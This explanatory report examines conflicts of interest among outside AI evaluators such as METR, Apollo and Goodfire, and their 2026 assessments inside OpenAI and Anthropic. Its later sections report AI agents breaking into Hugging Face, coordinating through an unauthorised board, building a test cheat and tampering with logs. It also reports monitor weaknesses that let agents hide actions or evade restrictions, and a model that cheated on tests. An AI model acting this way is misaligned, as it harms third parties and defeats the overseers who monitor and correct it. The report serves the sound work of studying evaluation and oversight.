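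Donations can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers give METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units developers use to meter model use). METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that cut it off would disrupt more than one assessment. Publishing the dollar value of these tokens alongside the donations would help outsiders judge how heavily METR relies on the tokens.

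METR labels 19 of the 22 risk assessments it lists from March 2023 to September 2026 as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Every listed assessment of an American company's model therefore involved the company.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said that companies had supplied some non-public access and computing credits for pilot evaluations, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

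Company laptops are a normal security measure, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists them, along with activity logs and staff vetting, among the terms a developer might reasonably set. But it warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. An evaluator who drafts criticism of a company on that company's laptop may not know who can read the draft.

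*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the money, computing and model access it uses. It counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but it counts a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's. Under this scheme, METR controls its budget but only some of its computing.

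Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This result partly reflects the definition of independence, which includes being able to test a system aggressively without risking access to the infrastructure. The distinction between designing tests and controlling infrastructure still explains why refusing fees solves only part of METR's problem.

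### Products, investors and paying customers

Transluce is also a nonprofit. According to its *Governance*, it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work. It also develops Docent, a software tool for analysing what AI agents do. A nonprofit with a product can still have customers among the developers it tests, so its nonprofit status doesn't show where all its income comes from.

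Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive their users, got start-up money in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Apollo has tested.

For-profit evaluators such as Vals AI, which scores models on legal, financial and coding work, need revenue and answer to shareholders. How this affects their work depends on who their customers are. A bank choosing between models wants accurate scores because it will use the model it picks, while a developer that wants a number for its launch announcement would rather have a high one. An evaluator that serves both should tell its readers how much each kind of customer pays.

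The most awkward ownership tie so far involves Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) connects the two announcements and notes that neither says whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still holds the shares.

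If Goodfire works as an embedded assessor at OpenAI, it will have a shareholder that could benefit from a harsh report and a host that would prefer a favorable one. These pressures might partly cancel out, but nobody can assume that they do. The shareholding also creates a confidentiality problem, because an embedded assessor may see internal systems that OpenAI has good reason to keep from Goodfire's shareholders. There is no public evidence that Goodfire has slanted a finding or leaked anything.

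### FrontierMath, paid for by OpenAI

An earlier dispute was more about secrecy than payment. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Under its contract with OpenAI, Epoch could not disclose this until around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

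Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and scored it at about 10%. OpenAI's higher December figure came from a different version of the model with more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch's lower score makes it unlikely that OpenAI's money had bought a flattering result. The mathematicians still had a fair complaint, because they might have refused to write the problems if they had known who was paying for them and who would see the answers.

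### Donors who own shares in developers

METR's rule against donations from developers' employees does not mention investors. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass accused METR of a conflict of interest through Moskovitz. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and Coefficient Giving, that both support METR, and that METR in turn gives Anthropic curiously positive reviews. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos reported the claim without checking it.

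According to Protos, Forbes found that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and it later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

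Moskovitz's reply addresses his own finances but not a smaller conflict. When a foundation's Anthropic shares rise, it has more to give away, so the groups it funds benefit when Anthropic does well. This gives them a weak, indirect reason to be gentle with Anthropic, though many of the same donors also worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, which gives the groups a reason to be strict.

The connection to METR is the weakest part of the claim. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list includes unnamed "many others" and pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from several donors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also includes funding among the subjects it sorts into six confidentiality levels, from public to tightly restricted. METR could largely settle the matter by naming every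 donor who gave more than a modest amount, including those behind the pooled funds, and stating which of them hold large stakes in AI developers.

El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist who opposes much of the regulation that METR's supporters want, so he has interests of his own, and his criticism has to be judged on the records.

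### Former and future employees

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced many such connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Another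 is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani has since co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

An evaluator would be hard to staff without former employees of AI developers. Few others know how developers train and deploy their most capable models, and Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. An evaluator that banned former employees would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more problems. Former employees may favor a company because they still have friends and shares there, or be biased against it because they left thinking it was reckless.

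Future jobs are a more serious problem, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it. METR tries to reduce the temptation by offering base salaries it describes as competitive with those of top AI labs. That helps, but a nonprofit can't match shares in a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Evaluators sometimes go to work for developers. Mikita Balesni, a co-author of Apollo Research's 2024 study of scheming by AI models, later worked at OpenAI. The company fired him and two colleagues in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others, Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed that. If they are right, hiring from evaluators gave OpenAI at least one employee who was more willing to talk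 to outsiders than the company wanted.

### METR's reasonable-person test

In the part of its conflict-of-interest policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR tells staff to write down every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed. Staff then ask whether publishing all this would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

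The test covers situations that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship or an old quarrel. But METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think, and people tend to find their own conflicts less worrying than strangers do. METR could show the written account to a few people with no connection to METR or the developer and ask what they think.

In US health research, the research team doesn't decide whether its members have conflicts of interest. Federal rules require institutions that receive Public Health Service funding to name an official to oversee conflicts. At the research organisation RAND, lawyers in the general counsel's office review staff members' financial interests, decide whether a conflict exists and draw up a plan to manage it, according to RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026). When the rules require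 it, they also arrange a review of work already done. The lawyers are RAND employees, so the oversight isn't fully external, but they aren't responsible for finishing the research.

The part of METR's test that Bak-Coleman quotes also concerns only the staff who work on an assessment, but he applies it to METR's donors and to the whole network of evaluators. It is fair to ask whether those groups meet it.

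### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete and attach to a report. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

The evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz as first author, followed by Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum, and Foster works at METR. Doctors and accountants also write many of their own rules. Drafters with experience in a field know the practical difficulties, but they have little reason to write a rule that would disqualify them.

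AEF-1 also has rules on access, time, computing and freedom over method. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes four of its provisions on independence.

- Section 2.2, on control, requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4, on disclosure, requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
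- Item 3 of section 2.4 covers equity, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.
- Item 5 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

The wording on control covers only what the developer did during the evaluation, so a company that could cut off an evaluator's main source of income, but didn't threaten to, could still satisfy it. An ordinary fee is also not the same as financial control, so an evaluator that charges the developer could meet section 2.2 as long as the fee gave the developer no power over the evaluator.

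### The September 2026 letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared on 18 September, and the number later passed 200. The signatories, all acting in a personal capacity, include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and several other evaluators.

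The letter has five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of frontier AI companies, and each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They should have the same access as senior staff doing similar work. They should also be protected from retaliation, including loss of funding, if their conclusions embarrass the company.

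The signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control. They say that no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no part of the evaluators' pay should depend on what they find. These terms allow a flat fee, like the one in Gujarat, but not a bonus for a good result. The letter does not define "significant", so an evaluator and a developer could disagree about whether a modest consulting contract counts.

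Goodfire would be a good test of the ownership rule. If Anthropic has a small minority stake in Goodfire, most people wouldn't say it owns or governs the company, but they might still want to know the size of the stake and whether it comes with a board seat before relying on Goodfire's assessment of OpenAI.

### Testing AEF-1 against its critic

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay, published in November 2026, by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied in December that it was full of loopholes. He found that it had about 19 pages and 39 references, that nearly all the references were specific to AI, and that it did not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

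He compares AEF-1 with the rules of the journal *PNAS* and those of the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology (AHA/ACC), whose expert panels write treatment guidelines. *Financial Disclosure for Multicenter Clinical Trials*, which gives advice from NIDDK, a US government health institute, is another useful comparison.

| Possible conflict | AEF-1 | September letter | Medical research |
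|---|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting | the specific question covers current work only | a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | *PNAS* looks back 48 months; NIDDK looks back one year for pay |
| Offer of a job | no specific question | the same general duty | NIDDK lists arrangements for future employment |
| Control by a rival developer | does not bar it, but requires disclosure of a rival's equity | no frontier AI company may own or govern the evaluator | AHA/ACC count ties to makers of competing products |
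| Shares held by a sister | no specific question | the same general duty | NIDDK covers spouses, partners and dependent children |

Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment. Someone who left OpenAI on Friday and began assessing it on Monday could truthfully answer "no" to the AEF-1 question. The general duty in section 2.4 should still lead to disclosure, since most readers would consider such a recent job relevant. But busy people tend to answer only the questions on a checklist, and a general duty is easy to interpret leniently.

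METR has handled two evaluators' ties to AI companies differently. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. One of the evaluators on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was again "No", which was accurate. The question did not require METR to mention the talks, but METR did so in disclosures published with the assessment, where Bak-Coleman learned of them.

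The second case is stronger evidence of a flaw in the checklist than of dishonesty at METR. Together, the two cases suggest that the general duty leaves too much to the judgement of whoever fills in the form, although METR may also have become stricter between May and November. The form could include one question about jobs and consulting over the previous three or four years and another about any current talks, which would take a minute to answer.

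Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to the safety document for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. His consulting may have made him unusually well qualified to work on that report. Readers could weigh this for themselves if AEF-1 called for disclosure of past consulting.

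Disclosure has limits, because a reader who learns that an evaluator hopes for a job at Anthropic doesn't know how much to discount the findings. The AHA/ACC rules for cardiology panels are better here, because a member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Neither the *PNAS* rule nor the NIDDK advice goes that far, since both mainly concern what people must disclose. AI evaluators seldom vote, but they could similarly let a conflicted colleague explain how a company's systems work and have someone else draw the conclusions.

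Bak-Coleman is also right about how section 2.2 treats rival developers. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching the section. The September letter, published more than two months before his second essay, closes most of this gap for embedded evaluators because its ownership rule applies to every frontier AI company. The Forum could copy that rule into AEF-1.

In his criticism on family ties, he asks for more than some medical rules require. In his invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and then evaluates it. NIDDK's guidelines wouldn't specifically cover the sister either. AEF-1's general duty should still require the man to disclose the transfer. A rule against giving shares away to avoid a conflict would address such transfers more reliably than a longer list of relatives.

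Bak-Coleman finds nothing in AEF-1 that specifically requires evaluators to disclose their donors' shareholdings. This is an omission, because a charity's largest donor may own billions of dollars of shares in the company under test. Evaluators may not know what all their donors own, but they could ask the largest ones and disclose which of them decline to answer.

The remaining criticism is that evaluators hope to be invited back, and no disclosure form can remove that hope. METR acknowledges the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, and the Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation. Such protection would be hard to enforce, because a company that dislikes an evaluator can choose another one next time and say it wanted different expertise, which the letter's signatories themselves encourage companies to seek. Evaluators would be safer if developers promised them several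 years of access in advance, or could not choose whom to admit.

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum describes AEF-1 as one example of the terms that credible evaluation needs and expects that "far more work will be necessary". Most of the changes Bak-Coleman wants would be short enough to fit on a single page.

### Whether the ties have changed any findings

Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but his evidence supports a weaker claim, that evaluators have many ties to the industry and that AEF-1 doesn't cover some of them. He doesn't identify a wrong measurement, or a conclusion that changed because of a donor, a shareholder or a job offer. In his first essay he argues that perception matters as well as influence, because the public won't accept oversight from people it doesn't trust. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators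 had an equally friendly web of funders.

Bak-Coleman also links to the Cochrane review of drug trials, which found more favourable results when manufacturers funded the trials. This is a good reason to worry about evaluators who take fees from developers. It applies much less to METR, which takes no fees and whose alleged link to Anthropic runs through a donor's foundation and one or more other charities. That link may still influence METR, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be as large.

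METR has published findings unfavourable to OpenAI, including a report that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, according to Business Standard. These findings show that free tokens don't prevent METR from criticising a company that supplies them. They don't disprove Bass's theory that METR favours Anthropic, because METR could do so and still be hard on Anthropic's main rival. To test his theory, other evaluators would have to examine the same Anthropic evidence and reach their own conclusions.

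Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that information about AI risk should be public because nobody can develop sound safety standards from opaque judgements. She describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether training taught their models to game the tests.

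When methods are this unsettled, evaluators rely more on judgement, and a conflict of interest can influence their findings more, as it did among the forensic experts. AI evaluators are probably at greater risk of bias when they write that a company's safety case is "reasonable" than when they count how many tasks a model completed.

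## Outside assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave, or agreed to give, outside researchers non-public access to models, records and staff. METR took part in most of this work. The companies kept a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report, but its scope varied a lot between assessments. The assessments also differed in how much time evaluators had, whom they could talk to, and how much they could tell readers about the removed material.

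### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, The Decoder reported, METR argued that AI companies should log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers. METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" were behind an agent's misbehaviour and how its training had produced them.

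OpenAI allowed a fairly small investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days on the premises. Their data turned out to have gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI also defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the team mostly kept to those dates.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes, isolated computer environments that should have kept them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

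Three people couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents. The team said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators mostly used an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. One agent's summary of a transcript did not make clear that the behaviour in it was malicious and deceptive. The same model might well repeat the mistake on a second reading.

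The team also couldn't question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible to its own researchers too. METR estimated that the investigation, which included six days on site, used about $400,000 worth of tokens at list prices. OpenAI covered the expense, which made it a large gift in kind.

Redactions were a smaller problem. METR states at the top of the report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text. The investigation was weak mainly because the team had too little time and couldn't examine the main model. Without it, though, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents did.

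### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's software for monitoring agents working inside the company for misbehaviour. CNA reported that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide some of their actions from the monitoring, and another could have let coding agents get around their restrictions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published, so for now readers have only OpenAI's word for them. A return visit to check the fixes would work like the back-checks in Gujarat and take much less time than the original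 test.

A METR employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, which lists that report under 26 March, so it would be unfair to treat such weaknesses as peculiar to OpenAI. OpenAI was also expanding its system during the pilot, while the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before the first day.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

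There is a good case for keeping the details of a security test quiet, since they could help an attacker, including an AI agent that reads the summary. That doesn't justify hiding whether anything was redacted. A reader of the summary can't tell if OpenAI removed a working exploit, an embarrassing conclusion or nothing at all. One sentence on whether the missing material mattered would not have helped an attacker. In the spring, METR was able to include such a sentence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

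### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development was much larger, taking the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, figures on staff numbers and training compute (the computing power used to train models), and its own forecasts. METR also held about fifteen interviews with employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

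The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR considered the figure very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

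The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the doubling depends partly on METR's judgement about which analysis is best.

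METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It is less sure about the rest, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

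Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

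Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Its result deserves somewhat more trust because the team doesn't seem to have merely found what it was looking for, though the result could still be wrong.

In the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate therefore required data that was not public, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators inside but also means that outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

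### The public and private versions of a risk report

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automating AI research. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR had access to a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

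METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was literally true of that number, but few readers would have guessed a figure so close to two. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

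The difference matters because Anthropic has set thresholds at which it should take extra care. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that, from her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

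Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version, without which METR could not have made the comparison. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had "complete independence" in forming them. He promised a report analyzing the company's pace and how it measured up to the policy.

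### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and according to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

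Readers therefore can't check some of METR's most important claims. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would hold Anthropic back within the next 12 months. If that is right, the pace could increase further. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR admits that its view of them changed several times during the study and that it isn't confident in its conclusion. METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

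McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing it would probably speed up its competitors. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much it would have redacted for safety alone.

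Another evaluator, or a government body such as UK AISI, could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish a page on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The public would get a second opinion without the company revealing anything useful to a rival.

### Publishing bad news about a host

METR had published unwelcome findings about Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the company's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR criticised a survey of Anthropic's model users for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later in the year.

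These reviews weaken Kevin Bass's claim that METR goes easy on Anthropic. They also show that an evaluator can publish criticism and still be invited back, at least by one company in one year. But they can't show what METR chose to leave out, or how it would behave if a company had already threatened to cut it off.

Parts of METR's November report could help Anthropic. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may welcome the finding that it is improving its models twice as fast. The doubled pace also supports the case for slowing the industry down, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September. The finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is better evidence of METR's independence, because it is hard to see how the company gains from it.

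A company's right to redact an evaluator's report can bias what the public sees, even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusions. The company has little reason to remove favourable evidence unless a rival could use it, so unfavourable conclusions may appear with less support and look weaker than favourable ones. An evaluator can limit this bias by describing the kind of evidence behind each conclusion and how far the conclusion depends on redacted material. METR tried this but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

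### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October, while the study of its pace was under way. CNA reported that the six METR employees who received company hardware and office space also got access to tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices at the company without prior approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

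McCandlish described the pace study as separate from this arrangement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that study, but the October terms let it remove much less. A forecast of a future model's test scores, for example, is neither customer data nor a description of how the model is built. If Anthropic applies the October terms strictly, it should have to leave more evidence in METR's next report. But the phrase "certain details" is open to interpretation, and the first report about a serious incident will show how Anthropic interprets it.

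### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to its promises under the White House Accord. OpenAI agrees on the scope with each assessor at the start. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

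Apollo has the largest role. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it couldn't assess.

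METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and be able to test copies of the model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such assessments, which was for a broad survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitoring system, but not on its scope.

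Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is significant because a company's newest internal models may be much more capable than the models it sells. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

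Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training and help OpenAI's staff fix problems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. If OpenAI directs what Goodfire does, the work would be close to first-party activity under ISO/IEC's definitions. The work may still make the models safer, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as an independent check.

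The table compares five of the year's assessments, with a dash where CNA did not report the term.

| | Hugging Face incident (OpenAI) | Monitoring pilot (OpenAI) | Pace study (Anthropic) | METR's embedded staff (Anthropic) | Apollo (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | mostly 7–13 July, dates set by OpenAI | internal monitoring system | effect of AI on the pace of research | risks, incidents and safety practices | four claims agreed with OpenAI |
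| Staff and time | 3 people, 6 days on site | 2 people, 3 weeks | about 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | 6 people, from October | 6 people, 4 months |
| Access | incident records, but not the main model | code and documentation | internal data and private risk report | similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | selected models, data and monitoring systems |
| Contact with employees | through a technical contact | some technical staff | about 15 interviews | – | pre-approved staff, others through OpenAI |
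| What the company may redact | sensitive information | sensitive information | anything non-public | limited categories | confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| May the evaluator disclose redactions? | yes | no | yes | – | yes, with their effect on the conclusions |
| Power to block publication | OpenAI, for redacted details | OpenAI, for all but a broad summary | Anthropic, for evidence but not the main conclusions | no prior approval needed | OpenAI, for redacted details and some employee statements |

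Apollo's terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove findings simply because it dislikes them. Apollo also has much more time. If all six people work full-time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times as many as METR put into studying Anthropic's pace.

### Apollo's attestation rule

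Under the most unusual term, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it on the record) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Part of this is ordinary good practice. An engineer may misremember a date or speak confidently about another team's work, and an evaluator who prints every remark will repeat some of these mistakes. A formal statement also commits OpenAI to a version of events, so a false statement should do the company more harm.

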